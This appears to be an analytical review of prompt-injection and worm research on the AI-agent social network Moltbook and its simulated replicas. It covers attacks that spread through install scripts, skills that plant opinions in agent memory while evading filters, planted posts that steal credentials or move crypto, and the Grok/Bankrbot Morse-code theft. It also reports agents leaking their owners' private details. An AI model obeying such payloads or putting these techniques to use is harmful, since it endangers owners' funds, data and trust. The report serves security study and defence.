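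The searches also failed when agents had an empty SOUL.md, although these agents had been the easiest to infect by direct message. The searches failed even when the payload was a harmless instruction to create a text file stating that the agents were part of the agent network.

The first reader caught the payload from a post that the researchers had planted, but these payloads never spread from an infected agent to another agent. In the direct-message chain, about half of all meetings led to such a transfer.

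### Why the reposts failed

Agents distrusted what they read on a social network, as they had distrusted messages in the direct-message chain when told they were on one. On Clawstagram, the payload also had to compete with other posts for the agent's attention. Both problems made the first infection rare, even though the search had tailored the post to that agent.

Infected agents rewrote the payload, so the next reader got a worse version. One planted post described a tradition of welcoming newcomers. It included a sample to adapt and a request that each reader create a file, add a note to SOUL.md about being a welcomer, and publish a welcome. In the published excerpt, the infected agent wrote a philosophical reflection on arriving at the site. The agent listed the steps in passing but didn't ask anyone to follow them, and it left out the text that belonged in the file.

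Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute such changes largely to the other posts, which were full of similar philosophy. The competing posts therefore hindered the spread in two ways, by distracting the agent that read them and by influencing what it wrote. The successful action payloads in the direct-message chain had avoided such changes by including an instruction to copy the text exactly. The welcoming post instead included a request for each agent to write its own version, which may suit a forum better but makes it easier for the agent to leave out the instructions.

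These failures don't rule out a very low success rate, which could still matter on a large site. Even if 300 readers had seen reposts and none had become infected, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. At that rate, the number of infections would keep growing if each post had a little over 100 readers. A replica that tests one reader at a time can't easily detect a payload with such a low success rate.

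### A script that does the copying

The team had one partial success, which it describes as cheating. It took the payload that persuades agents to install software and changed the install script. Running the new script replaced the agent's SOUL.md and memory with infected versions, so the agent no longer had to save anything itself.

The new SOUL.md gave the agent a persona preoccupied with whether every agent's software produced identical output. The agent would post an urgent request for others to run a check and report the result. It would warn that their usual tools gave the wrong answer and include a command to install the right one, which readers had to run to take part. The example post didn't ask readers to copy the payload, so a model that refuses self-replication requests had less reason to refuse this one.

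On Gemini 3 Flash, this method passed the infection to the next agent about 60% of the time. The same payload worked about 5% of the time on GPT-5.4 and never on Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are for one hop. Later hops should succeed about as often, since each infected agent starts with the same SOUL.md, though an agent's other files might interfere. The researchers didn't test later hops.

If the rates held, an infected agent on a site where every agent used Gemini 3 Flash would need two readers to infect more than one other agent on average. If every agent used GPT-5.4, it would need more than 20. A real site has a mixture of models. If one reader in 20 were as susceptible as Gemini 3 Flash and the others never ran the script, about 3% of readers would become infected. A post would then need at least 34 readers to pass the same threshold. A post on Moltbook could plausibly get that many,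 so this hybrid attack is more worrying than the failed payloads.

It is also easier to block. Banning shell commands barely slowed AgentWorm, but here the command itself causes the infection, so an agent that can't run it can't be infected this way. Whoever hosts the script can also remove it.

The attacker's service in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had the same purpose as this script. When assistants had to carry the whole attack in memory instead, the attack got weaker with every hop. In both studies, the attack worked better when the model had to trigger the copying but not do all of it.

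### How closely the replica matched Moltbook

Clawstagram differed from Moltbook in ways that could have hindered a payload. Only a few agents had written posts, and nobody else posted while an agent was visiting. When an infected agent returned after the simulated two hours, it often recognised the same names, so it may have seen little point in spreading the message to them again. The earlier posts also covered a much narrower range of subjects than Moltbook does, and a payload might keep its meaning better among practical tips than among essays on digital souls.

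Other features of the test setup also helped the payload. Every reader received it as the newest post, whereas most agents on Moltbook would never fetch it. Every reader had also just joined, so a post about what newcomers should do was relevant. The researchers used new accounts to keep the tests cheap, but an agent with an established routine might react differently.

As in the direct-message chain, the search may have missed subtler payloads. Papadopoulos and colleagues still consider the replica easier to attack than Moltbook. That seems right for getting agents to read the post, but less clear for getting them to repost it, because the site's uniform style contributed to the dilution.

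Microsoft found that single malicious messages spread through networks of agents even when the agents used frontier models such as GPT-5, a result that seems more favourable to attackers. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) covers attacks on an internal platform. According to copilot-autogent's *What Red-Teaming Misses When Agents Talk to Each Other*, the platform had more than 100 agents, each representing a person and running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model. In Microsoft's earlier market simulation, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection.

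The two results involve different models, so they don't show that a network makes the same model more vulnerable. Microsoft's result also doesn't necessarily conflict with Clawstagram's. Microsoft's agents had direct messages, a marketplace and a reputation system as well as forums, so a message could spread without an agent reposting it on a forum.

### Planting opinions in an agent's memory

A comment on a feed can influence its readers even if none of them pass it on. Seo, Choi and colleagues tested this in *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), using a local platform based on Moltbook. They filled it with discussions adapted from Reddit and added ten agents as participants. A separate OpenClaw agent read the popular threads every day and summarised them for its owner. The attacker wanted this agent to favour a particular brand, politician or policy, or to believe a rumour about a celebrity.

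The attacker posted comments that stated an opinion and contained no instructions. The attacker also published a skill for summarising feeds, which the agent's owner installed. To mark these comments, the attacker replaced certain words with synonyms in a pattern that only the skill could detect. The skill then had the agent save each marked comment to memory with a note on the decisions it was relevant to.

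Across six smaller models, an average of 98% of the agent's later answers supported the attacker's position, compared with 18% when its memory was clean. On GPT-5.5, the share rose from 42% to 91%.

The skill was responsible for nearly all of this effect. Seo and colleagues removed parts of the attack in a test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows the share of answers that took the attacker's side:

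| Subject | Clean memory | Comments without the marking or notes | Marked comments saved | Marked comments saved with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brands | 27% | 22% | 83% | 100% |
| Celebrity rumours | 45% | 6% | 14% | 99% |
| Policies | 8% | 3% | 85% | 98% |
| Politicians | 6.5% | 13% | 84.5% | 100% |

Without the marking and notes, the planted comments were lost among ordinary ones. On three of the four subjects, the agent took the attacker's side less often than it had with a clean memory. This fits the earlier heartbeat experiments, in which agents never saved misleading advice to long-term memory unless someone asked them to save something. A stranger who can only comment would have trouble giving an agent lasting opinions, but a skill the owner trusts can include the request to save.

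Splitting the attack in two also made it hard to detect. A filter that used a language model to look for malicious instructions flagged only seven of the 7,000 comments. When the researchers added an instruction to save the opinion, the filter flagged all of them. The skill passed eight scanners and ClawHub's automated checks, since deciding what to remember is a normal task for a summarising skill.

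The planted opinions also affected tasks unrelated to the feed. When owners asked for an email draft without expressing a view, 93% to 100% of the drafts favoured the attacker's position. The attack was weaker when it contradicted the model's existing knowledge. GPT-5.5 accepted a planted conspiracy claim about a historical event in 28% of cases, but in 63% when the researchers replaced the recognisable names with invented ones.

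### Leaks without a payload

Posting can also expose an owner's data even when nobody has attacked the agent. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated 25 days on a Reddit-style site with 2,533 agents and 124 communities. They based the agents' personalities and the communities on an early snapshot of Moltbook. Roughly equal numbers of agents ran on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. The agents could search, read, post, reply, vote and keep notes in a MEMORY.md file.

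Each agent also had a made-up human owner. Its system prompt included a profile with about 97 facts about that person, covering ten areas such as health, money, work, legal matters and relationships. These facts were already in the agent's context window, so it didn't need to open a file or search an inbox to find them. An OpenClaw agent on default settings runs a similar risk, though its owner's recent conversation probably contains fewer private facts than these profiles.

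The agents wrote about 111,000 posts and replies. A language model compared each one with its author's profile and judged whether it revealed private information out of place. It flagged about 2,500, or roughly 2%, an average of about one leak per agent in less than a month. Identity details leaked most often, followed by employment, schedules and mental health.

Priyanshu and colleagues describe their counts as an upper bound, because the judge could mistake an acceptable disclosure for a violation. A first name and a medical history also count equally as leaks, although the medical history is usually much more harmful. Still, an attacker could collect the damaging disclosures by reading the site, with no injection to detect and no need for any agent to follow the attacker's instructions.

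The chance of a leak depended heavily on where the agent was posting. Less than 2% of content leaked something in communities about memory and software tools, compared with over 16% in the one for introductions. An agent asked to introduce itself may treat its owner's details as part of the answer.

### Did agents learn to leak from one another?

When one reply in a thread leaked private information, the next reply also did so in 12.8% of cases, compared with 1.6% after a reply that leaked none. Priyanshu and colleagues interpret this as social contagion, in which one agent's disclosure of private information makes the next agent more likely to share it.

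The thread's subject could also explain this pattern. Neighbouring replies are in the same community and usually answer the same post. A leaking reply is therefore more likely to be in a thread that invites personal details, where the next reply would be at high risk of leaking them anyway.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 9% of replies are in communities where 16% of replies leak, and that the other 91% are in communities where only 0.4% do. Suppose also that agents have no influence on one another. The overall rate is then

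0.09 × 16% + 0.91 × 0.4% ≈ 1.8%

which matches the study's overall rate for replies. About 80% of leaking replies come from the high-risk communities. The chance that the reply after a leak also leaks is therefore about

0.80 × 16% + 0.20 × 0.4% ≈ 12.9%

After a clean reply, the same calculation gives 1.6%. These invented communities reproduce the study's result almost exactly without any contagion.

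Agents may still have influenced one another. In experiments on cheating that controlled what each agent saw, Vaid found that other agents' example strongly influenced behavior. To show the same for leaks, researchers would need to compare replies in threads that were identical except for an earlier disclosure.

### Planted disclosures and privacy instructions

Priyanshu and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, in which one agent at a time used a frozen copy of the site. In some versions, they planted posts in which invented agents casually shared details about their owners. The posts appeared in one, three, five or all of the communities, with enough fake upvotes to put them at the top. These posts normalised sharing without the attacker needing to send the agent a payload.

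The researchers tested seven models from OpenAI and Google with ten new owner profiles. Agents generally leaked more as they took more actions. After 50 tool calls, several models had leakage rates of around 50% to 60%, while some stronger ones were at 20% to 30%. These rates are far above the 2% in the open simulation, but the planted posts aren't the only difference between the two experiments. In some runs, for example, the researchers signed the agent up for communities that matched its owner's interests. The main results also pool the different versions of the site, so they don't show how much of the leakage the planted posts caused.

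In half of the runs, the system prompt told the agent not to disclose private information. The number of posts and replies that leaked something fell for most models, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Leaks without the instruction | Leaks with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,296 | 482 | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2,889 | 2,194 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 2,624 | 2,102 | 20% |

In one extreme case, an agent told to withhold private details revealed some in 27 of its 29 posts and replies. The instruction is worth including, especially for GPT-5, but it doesn't reliably protect a secret that is already in the context window. Owners can prevent such leaks by not giving the agent the secret at all.

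More detailed privacy instructions can backfire. *AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) tested eight models in simulated conversations where agents had to coordinate while protecting their owners' information. In group chats with no privacy guidance and no outside attacker, between 16% and 30% of the private facts leaked at least partly. Instructions to replace a sensitive fact with a vaguer version, such as "some health considerations" for a diagnosis, sometimes led agents to bring up subjects they would otherwise have left alone.

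## Injection attempts counted on Moltbook

Anyone can write a malicious post on Moltbook, whereas in a simulation researchers decide which ones the agents will read. Several groups have searched archives of the site for malicious posts. Their results range from about 0.1% to 28% of the content, largely because they counted different things.

### Searching for suspicious wording

The earliest count dates from 31 January 2026, three days after the launch. In *Risk Assessment Report*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) examined 19,802 posts that their monitoring program had recorded, a little under half of all posts on the site at the time. In 506 of them, or 2.6%, they found instructions aimed at any AI agent that read the post. They also found 28 comments with ready-made commands for the site's programming interface (API), which an agent could run, for example, to follow an account. The report doesn't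 list all its search patterns, so it is hard to tell how many of the 506 were false alarms.

Riegler and Gautam released their recordings as the Moltbook Observatory Archive. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched the archive up to 5 February, when it held 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. A pattern-matching program flagged 15,915 attacks, about 3% of all items. It labelled 61.5% of the attacks API injection, 31.9% social engineering and 3.7% prompt injection.

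The last figure, about 590 items, covers only a narrow style of attack. Commands posted for other agents to run are also prompt injections in the usual sense, and so are persuasive posts that get an agent to drop its rules. The team writes that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection, but the percentages count attempts and don't measure how many worked.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues also found that attack posts averaged 309 points, six times the average of 51 for other posts. Four posts with 586,000 to 731,000 points each account for most of that gap. All four used the language of awakening or autonomy, and one urged agents to question and break their safety guidelines. If all 15,915 flagged items were posts, these four earned more than half of the attack posts' points, and the others averaged about 136. If fewer than about 10,700 were posts and the rest were comments, the other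 attack posts averaged fewer points than ordinary posts.

The scores are doubtful in any case. The archive recorded only 27,269 agents, and a post on the site included working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system to send many votes at once. Attack posts averaged 8.0 comments, against 3.8 for other posts, but a few accounts may have distorted that average too. Three of the four top posts came from accounts that were among the site's four most prolific commenters.

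*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), an MSc project in Ireland, searched 137,014 posts and comments for keywords in seven categories and counted 13,799 injections, or 10.07%. The published breakdown by category appears to come from a smaller first collection. In that breakdown, 65% of the matches were "persona overrides", which tell the reader to take on a new identity, and 17% were embedded advertising. Only 4%, or 168 items, were direct orders to carry out a task. The keyword "DAN", the name of a well-known prompt for making chatbots ignore their rules, appeared 1,877 times, though some of these may be the common first name Dan.

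In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) used an even broader measure. They searched 39,026 posts from the Observatory archive for words that might prompt an action, such as "run", "should" and "steps", and 18.4% of the posts contained at least one. They call sharing such instructions risky, but their search doesn't distinguish attacks from good advice about backing up a database.

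### Judging whole posts

A language model can judge what a post is for, even if the post contains none of the expected words. The security firm 10a Labs used one to classify 228,684 posts published between 28 January and 13 February. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports the following results:

| Label | What it covers | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Normal discussion | 186,891 | 81.72% |
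| Toxic | Harassment, insults, hate speech | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Manipulative | Covert pressure, such as false authority or urgency | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious | Scams, theft of credentials, harmful commands | 3,378 | 1.48% |

The model classified another 513 posts as harmful without giving them a specific label, which brings the harmful total to 18.28%. Most of that total is in the manipulative category, which is the least reliable. Experts who reviewed about 400 posts disagreed with the model most often on that category, and the firm warns that the label may be too broad.

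The malicious category is more reliable because a cybersecurity expert reviewed the posts the model put in it. 10a Labs grouped these posts by meaning into 74 classes, including prompt injections, phishing and ordinary financial scams. The largest class, an automated trading-signal scam, accounted for about 6% of the malicious posts and came from two accounts.

If 1.48% of posts are malicious, an agent that reads 20 random posts has about a 26% chance of reading at least one malicious post. A real feed isn't random, and the malicious posts came in bursts, so many agents would have read none and some would have read several. Staying in reputable submolts wouldn't have helped much, since 10a Labs found harmful posts in ordinary discussions of trading, automation and agent tools.

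A larger study, *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), reported a much higher rate. It labelled 2.49 million posts and comments collected until 9 March, rating 7.2% as malicious, 17.3% as manipulative and 3.1% as toxic, for a total of 27.6%. The labelling program started from 44,376 posts that already had labels. It converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then gave each new item the label of the group of examples it most resembled.

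This method takes little enough computing to run on millions of items, but it spreads any errors in the original labels. Zerhoudi and colleagues credit those labels to two human experts, with GPT-5.1 used to validate the result, whereas the page for the *Moltbook Dataset with Annotations* credits them to GPT-5.2. The program also labelled almost half of all economic content malicious, and this topic made up more than half of the items it flagged as malicious. Moltbook was full of token promotions, some of them fraudulent, and a program that classifies by resemblance may not reliably separate the fraudulent ones from the rest.

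Comments made up 84% of the items in this study, whereas 10a Labs looked only at posts. Only about a fifth of the malicious comments were under malicious posts, so an agent that opens a harmless post can still encounter an attack in the replies.

### Three figures near 18%

Three of the studies report nearly the same headline rate, which could give the impression that they confirm one another:

| Study | Reported rate | What it counted | Out of |
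|---|---|---|---|
| Manik and Wang | 18.4% | Posts with at least one action word | 39,026 posts |
| 10a Labs | 18.28% | Posts a model judged toxic, manipulative or malicious | 228,684 posts |
| Keane, first collection | 18.85% | Posts and comments with keywords for seven attack types | 47,735 posts and comments |

Suppose one agent posts "You should run your backups at night", another insults a rival, and a third slips an advert into a comment. Only Manik and Wang would count the advice, and probably only 10a Labs would count the insult. Keane could count the advert, but the other two would not, because they calculated their rates from posts alone. None of these messages is a prompt injection in the sense of an attempt to take control of the reader.

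The third rate, 18.85%, also appears to be a mistake. Keane reports 4,209 injections among 47,735 items, which is 8.8%. The paper attributes the supposed fall to 10.07% in the larger collection to one account, moltshellbroker, which posted 27% of the early injections, but the paper's own counts show no fall.

Duplicate posts can change a rate as much as definitions do. On 31 January, two accounts called Hackerclaw and thehackerman published 7,179 posts, most of them nearly identical. Leaving these out would lower the rate in 10a Labs' data from 18.28% to about 15.6%. 10a Labs found 1,884 posts from these accounts with an injection asking for upvotes and follows. In the first count, Riegler and Gautam found only 60 posts by thehackerman, apparently from the same campaign. If their sample had included all 1,884, their rate would have been about 11% instead of 2.6%.

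The labels "malicious" and "injection" overlap only partly. One of the largest malicious classes in 10a Labs' data is misinformation about the collapse of civilisation, which needn't contain instructions for an agent. The malicious category also seems to leave out most of the 1,884 posts with the vote injection, because they would have made up more than half of all malicious posts, and the largest class held only about 200. The model presumably labelled those posts manipulative.

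Different searches of the same data can also produce different counts. Besides the 590 prompt injections, Zhang, Mei and colleagues report 5,105 "agent manipulation attempts" from a separate scan of the same archive for phrases telling an agent to ignore its previous instructions. That is almost nine times as many, although the two descriptions sound similar.

The most trustworthy of these rates for explicit attacks in posts is probably 1.48%, because an expert checked what the model flagged. It could still be too low, since checking flagged posts doesn't show how many attacks the model missed. Tenable's *Undercover on Moltbook* describes a site dominated by spam and scams, but much of what a visitor would call spam is harmless to an agent.

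### What the posts asked agents to do

The studies mostly sort attacks by wording or method, so there is no reliable count of attacks for each aim. But the published cases show how attackers pursued each aim.

**Credentials and owner data.** In one post that 10a Labs describes, the writer complained that its human shared API keys all the time, then asked other agents for their keys, which work like passwords for paid services. In a less obvious attempt, the poster offered all agents free access to Claude Opus 4.5 if they sent their requests through a server the poster recommended. Whoever ran that server could have read everything in an agent's context window, including its owner's messages, and altered the model's answers while the agent kept working and noticed nothing.

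An attacker may not need to ask an agent for its credentials, because agents sometimes post them publicly. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) report finding API keys, passwords and the seed phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets when they removed personal data from 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the site's first 12 days. Estimates of how often this happened vary widely. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found 572 strings that looked like API keys, posted by 101 agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found only a few dozen keys and access tokens in a much larger collection. None of those they could test still worked, though some were several days old by then and their owners may have cancelled them.

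**Moving funds.** The best-known case is a post that looked like a programming guide to using Base, a network built on Ethereum, with a code library called Viem. Text at the bottom was meant to make an agent skip its security checks and transfer 0.1 ETH, Ethereum's currency, to a particular address. An agent asked to learn about Base might well have fetched the guide, and an agent interested in the subject is more likely than most to have a wallet. The evidence that the post existed is secondhand. It comes from the news site AI-RADAR, which credits an unnamed researcher, gives no date for the discovery, and offers no evidence that any agent paid.

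Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* documents a similar attempt with screenshots. The attacker published a bait post in which an agent claimed to be sharing its human's private key in revenge for abuse. Agents drawn to the account would find its other threads, several of which ended with injected instructions to create a skill for transferring cryptocurrency with the confirmation step turned off. The bait post itself contained no instructions, so a filter that checked only that post would have found little to flag. Both cases involved an attempt to bypass confirmation, but neither source links them to the same attacker.

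**Installing or running something.** One agent announced a "master skill" and invited others to test it. The command in the post downloaded a file from an outside site into the agent's skills folder, where it would remain after the session ended, so the attacker could have influenced the agent long after the post had dropped out of the feed. Another post invited agents to help build a "hospital gateway" by running a single command, which would have run whatever the poster's server sent back. A third was presented as a three-minute guide to becoming a citizen of an agent government. According to 10a Labs, the package it recommended added the machine to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and stole its API keys.

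These posts rely on agents following setup instructions to join things, as they had all done to join Moltbook. A malicious skill link would also have been hard to notice among the many others on the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues extracted 971,325 links from posts and comments, and 48% pointed to the skill marketplace ClawHub, though a link to a skill isn't an attack by itself. Most of the site's links were in comments, in a pattern that suggested automated spam.

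Tran mentions reports of another variant, in which an agent stores an injection and acts on it later. That would make it hard for an owner to work out which post caused the damage.

The 1,884 posts from Hackerclaw and thehackerman opened with a cheerful greeting to the community, followed by a request for AI agents to upvote the post and follow Hackerclaw. The request was formatted to look like a hidden system message.

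Another account, named after Adolf Hitler, posted 17 of the 28 comments with API commands that Riegler and Gautam found. It tried to persuade agents, partly by telling them that any hesitation they felt was trained compliance and not their own judgment. In one comment, it urged readers to act on their reaction before the system talked them out of it, and gave them a command that would make them follow the account, with a space for their own API key.

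Zenity Labs describes a milder technique that needed no command. A post's text described it as already popular, and agents then made it popular by upvoting it. Other posts contained requests for agents to pass them on, including a chain post in the submolt m/askmoltys.

### Who wrote them

Some of the largest campaigns were clearly posted in bulk. At 16:06 UTC on 31 January, Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts in one minute. They carried a slogan about trading upvotes and uniting AI agents against humans, but no injection. The injection campaign began about half an hour later and included 1,018 posts in one minute. 10a Labs concludes that one human operator probably controlled the accounts behind both campaigns and posted through the site's programming interface. Moltbook had not yet introduced its puzzle for posters, and its weak posting limits let a short script publish all of these posts.

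Zerhoudi and colleagues found that ten of 30,528 accounts wrote 20.5% of all harmful content (toxic, manipulative and malicious items). The most prolific posted near-copies of the same comments. Several others varied their wording far more, which suggests that a language model wrote their text but doesn't show who told it to.

Counting accounts can also exaggerate the number of attackers. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that 3,734 agents, or 13.7%, showed at least one possible sign of coordination: matching posts, numbered names, nearly identical hours of activity, or replies to themselves. In the largest operation, 136 accounts posted the same message 2,411 times to create CLAW tokens. Self-replies are weak evidence of coordination, but the identical messages are hard to explain without a shared operator or template.

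Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents that act on their own from those that people direct. The method uses the timing of their posts. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person gives orders at odd times. For each author with at least five posts, Li calculated

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

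Of 9,838 authors, 15.3% had a value below 0.5 and counted as autonomous, 54.8% had a value above 1 and counted as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

Moltbook's 44-hour shutdown after the security breach offered a way to test this, because owners had to log their agents in again by hand. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% of the authors who posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This increase is consistent with people being closely involved with the irregular accounts.

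But an agent can also look irregular because its instructions have changed. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook's instruction file shortened the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of the period Li studied. If an agent posted on every visit for five days under each schedule, it would have 30 gaps of four hours and 240 gaps of half an hour. The average gap would be about 0.89 hours and the standard deviation about 1.10, giving a coefficient of variation of 1.24. Li's method would classify this agent as human-influenced even though it only followed its instructions. The method would also classify a spammer's script that ran on a regular timer as autonomous. The 54.8% is therefore a rough estimate, and it describes authors in general, not those who posted injections.

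Li's evidence of mass commenting is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, with less than a second between their coordinated actions, and their share fell to 0.5% after the site intervened. Thousands of copies posted by a script are not evidence of a worm spreading between agents, although an agent reading a post sees the same text whoever wrote it.

### Warnings from other agents

Some agents recognised attacks and told others. Zenity Labs found comments under the posts with the cryptocurrency injection in which agents analysed the attack in detail, told readers not to process the text, and pointed out that it could spread like a worm. Agents also explained why the post that advertised its own popularity was attracting votes.

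*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a post from 30 January in which one agent warned about skills themselves. It wrote that another agent had scanned all 286 skills then on the marketplace and found one that stole credentials. The skill posed as a weather tool but read the file that held the agent's secrets and sent them to an outside address. The warning agent proposed that authors sign their skills, that each skill list the access it needs, and that agents publish the results of their own scans.

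Such warnings were a minority of the replies. Zhang, Mei and colleagues classified 7.5% of responses to attack posts as defensive and 4.9% as compliant, though a compliant reply doesn't prove that the agent did anything. A further 17% discussed the post as philosophy. That may partly reflect what the program counted as an attack, since a manifesto about machine freedom is more likely to draw a philosophical reply than a command to transfer money is.

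Manik and Wang found that posts with action words drew a larger share of cautionary replies than other posts, and they interpret this as agents regulating one another. Their program identified cautionary replies by keywords such as "unsafe" and "risky". Posts about security are likely to contain instructions and to attract replies containing those words, even from agents that agree with the post. The pattern is consistent with agents policing risky advice, but the posts' subject matter could also explain it.

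Zerhoudi and colleagues, with far more data, found no evidence that agents enforce norms. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received any downvotes, and the ten most harmful authors collected 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. The two findings are compatible if agents warn one another in comments but rarely downvote what they warn about. In the heartbeat experiments, a doubtful comment sharply reduced the influence of a misleading post, so these warnings may have protected some readers. But they could only protect agents that fetched the comments as well as the post, and without downvotes, they did not lower the post in the feed.

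## Did agents obey, and did anything spread?

An archive of Moltbook contains accounts' posts, but no record of what agents did on their owners' machines. To measure obedience, researchers need a request whose effects they can see from outside, such as one to visit a website they control.

### Links that agents followed

A few weeks after Moltbook opened, researchers at the security firm Zenity Labs posted links to the firm's website in several submolts. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports more than 1,600 visits in under a week, from over 1,000 distinct IP addresses in more than 70 countries. The United States accounted for 468 of the addresses and Germany for 72.

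Getting agents to see the posts was the main difficulty. Some posts had been at the top of the "Hot" ranking for over 17 days, and the researchers estimated that a new one would need about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to reach the top ten. The remaining option was the list of newest posts, which agents fetched 15 at a time under the site's default instructions. Automated cryptocurrency spam arrived every few seconds and pushed other posts down. Zenity Labs gives two estimates of how long a post stayed visible, less than a minute and five to ten minutes, perhaps because the amount of spam varied.

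Such a short window would also hold back a worm. If 1,000 agents each fetch the newest posts once every 30 minutes, at random times, a post visible for five minutes reaches about 167 of them, and one visible for a minute reaches about 33. In the earlier example, where 2% of readers obeyed and 40% of those reposted the payload intact, a payload needed more than 125 readers per post to keep spreading, so it would die out if posts stayed visible for only a minute.

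Moltbook also limited new accounts to one post every two hours on their first day and one every 30 minutes after that. When the researchers reused a post that had done well, the site suspended the account for 24 hours, then for a week after another repeat. Penalizing repeated posts would hinder a worm, because exact copying kept payloads intact in the direct-message experiments. The rule evidently had gaps, though, since spammers were still flooding the site.

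The researchers got around both limits by opening more accounts and generating varied posts from templates. They also had their accounts upvote one another's posts. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the researchers' own accounts, and 19 comments from other accounts.

### Stories and crude injections

The researchers chose the wording by saving copies of the feed, replacing one post with a draft, and having their own agents read the result. These agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. They largely ignored simple prompt injections, and skipped or even downvoted posts that pushed hard for engagement. Non-English posts also did much worse than English ones.

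Narrative posts worked better, such as an agent's account of what it found when auditing an "agent mesh". So did posts that ended with an open question or discussed heartbeats, skills and configuration. Zenity Labs suggests that agents respond to these terms because their context windows already contain them. Agents on the live site seem to have engaged with similar topics. 10a Labs found that memory and context management was the largest topic among Moltbook's most discussed posts.

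Zenity Labs doesn't give success rates for the different styles, so it is unclear how much better the stories did. The researchers' first post on Moltbook was handwritten and resembled a prompt injection, yet it drew five upvotes, several comments and some visits to the website. A modified version got no upvotes or comments. With so few readers per post, that difference could easily be due to chance.

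### What a visit proves

An agent that visited the website had read a post and followed the link. This gives an attacker an opening, because the linked page enters the agent's context window and can contain instructions that never appeared on Moltbook. AgentWorm's web route also began with a link, but there an infected agent had several turns to persuade its target to follow the page's instructions.

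The campaign didn't try to get agents to do anything after visiting the page, so it doesn't show how many of them would have leaked data, installed a skill or sent a payment if the page had contained instructions to do so. Opening a link is a normal part of reading a forum, and an agent can do it without disobeying its owner, so the visits are better evidence that posts can attract agents than that posts can take control of them.

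The number of agents is also uncertain. Several agents can share one IP address, and one agent's address can change during the week. People can read Moltbook too, and Zenity Labs doesn't explain how it distinguished agents' visits from those of people or web crawlers that followed the same links. It reports more than 1,000 agents in its summary but "hundreds" in its conclusion. The country data may be partly misleading, since an agent on a rented server appears to be wherever the server is.

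No one can calculate an attack success rate, because the number of agents that read the posts is unknown. Zenity Labs also doesn't report how many posts it published. A second upvote from the same account cancels the first, so the 14 upvotes on the example post required at least 14 accounts. At one post every 30 minutes, 14 accounts could publish 672 posts a day. The 1,600 visits could have come from a few very effective posts or from thousands that mostly failed.

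Even so, Zenity Labs, an outside team with no special access, probably got hundreds of agents to open its page within a week. It flooded the site with posts from its own accounts, so it didn't need any agent to pass them on. Zenity says other agents began to republish variations of its posts, and interprets this as propagation. It gives three examples, but doesn't report whether the new versions kept the link or led anyone to the page. These posts may have been a first step in spreading the injection, or just agents writing about something they had read.

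### Asking agents directly

Tenable's researcher, who posed as an agent in the same period, had much less success asking agents to run a command. Agents may be more willing to open a page than to run a stranger's code, which could explain the difference. But Zenity Labs also used more accounts, tested its wording and coordinated votes, so the comparison doesn't show how much the type of request mattered.

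Friendly questions worked better. In a mock interview, the researcher asked agents what they liked about Moltbook and asked them to share something about their owners, such as a favourite colour. Many replies were spam, but some seemed genuine and revealed owners' first names or details of their lives, such as having cameras in a chicken coop. Tenable considers none of this particularly sensitive by itself, though an attacker could combine such details to identify someone. These agents revealed the information without an injected instruction, as did the agents in the simulated forum that leaked facts from their owners' profiles.

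The researcher also saw how a new agent would be received. Its first post, in the submolt for introductions, got no response. Its second, in the busiest submolt, immediately drew three spam replies. One invited the agent to join a church by running an installation command, another asked for a cryptocurrency wallet in connection with a bet, and the third promoted a marketplace and included a command to run.

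### Confirmed losses

The published studies and news reports include no confirmed case of an owner losing money or private data because an agent obeyed a post on Moltbook. When Zenity Labs documented the injections meant to steal cryptocurrency there, it had not verified that any worked. The site's best-known data exposure came from a vulnerability in the platform, as SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network* reports, and did not depend on an agent obeying anything.

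This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an owner whose password leaks may not notice for months and may never connect the leak to a post that an agent read during a heartbeat.

Attackers have caused at least one confirmed loss on X, where both people and agents post. In May 2026, someone took about three billion tokens of a cryptocurrency called DRB from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot that answers users there. The theft involved a second agent, Bankrbot, which takes plain-language orders from posts and can move funds. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* explains that Bankrbot's operator, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the service. Whoever controls an X account, including Grok's, also controls its wallet.

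The attacker first sent Grok's wallet a membership token that unlocked Bankrbot's transfer functions. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the attacker then had Grok decode a Morse code message. The message contained a transfer order. Grok passed it to Bankrbot, which sent the tokens to the attacker. Estimates of their value range from about $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr reported that about 80% of the funds came back. A group representing the token's community disputed Bankr's account, saying the attacker offered to return the money only after members had obtained the attacker's personal details.

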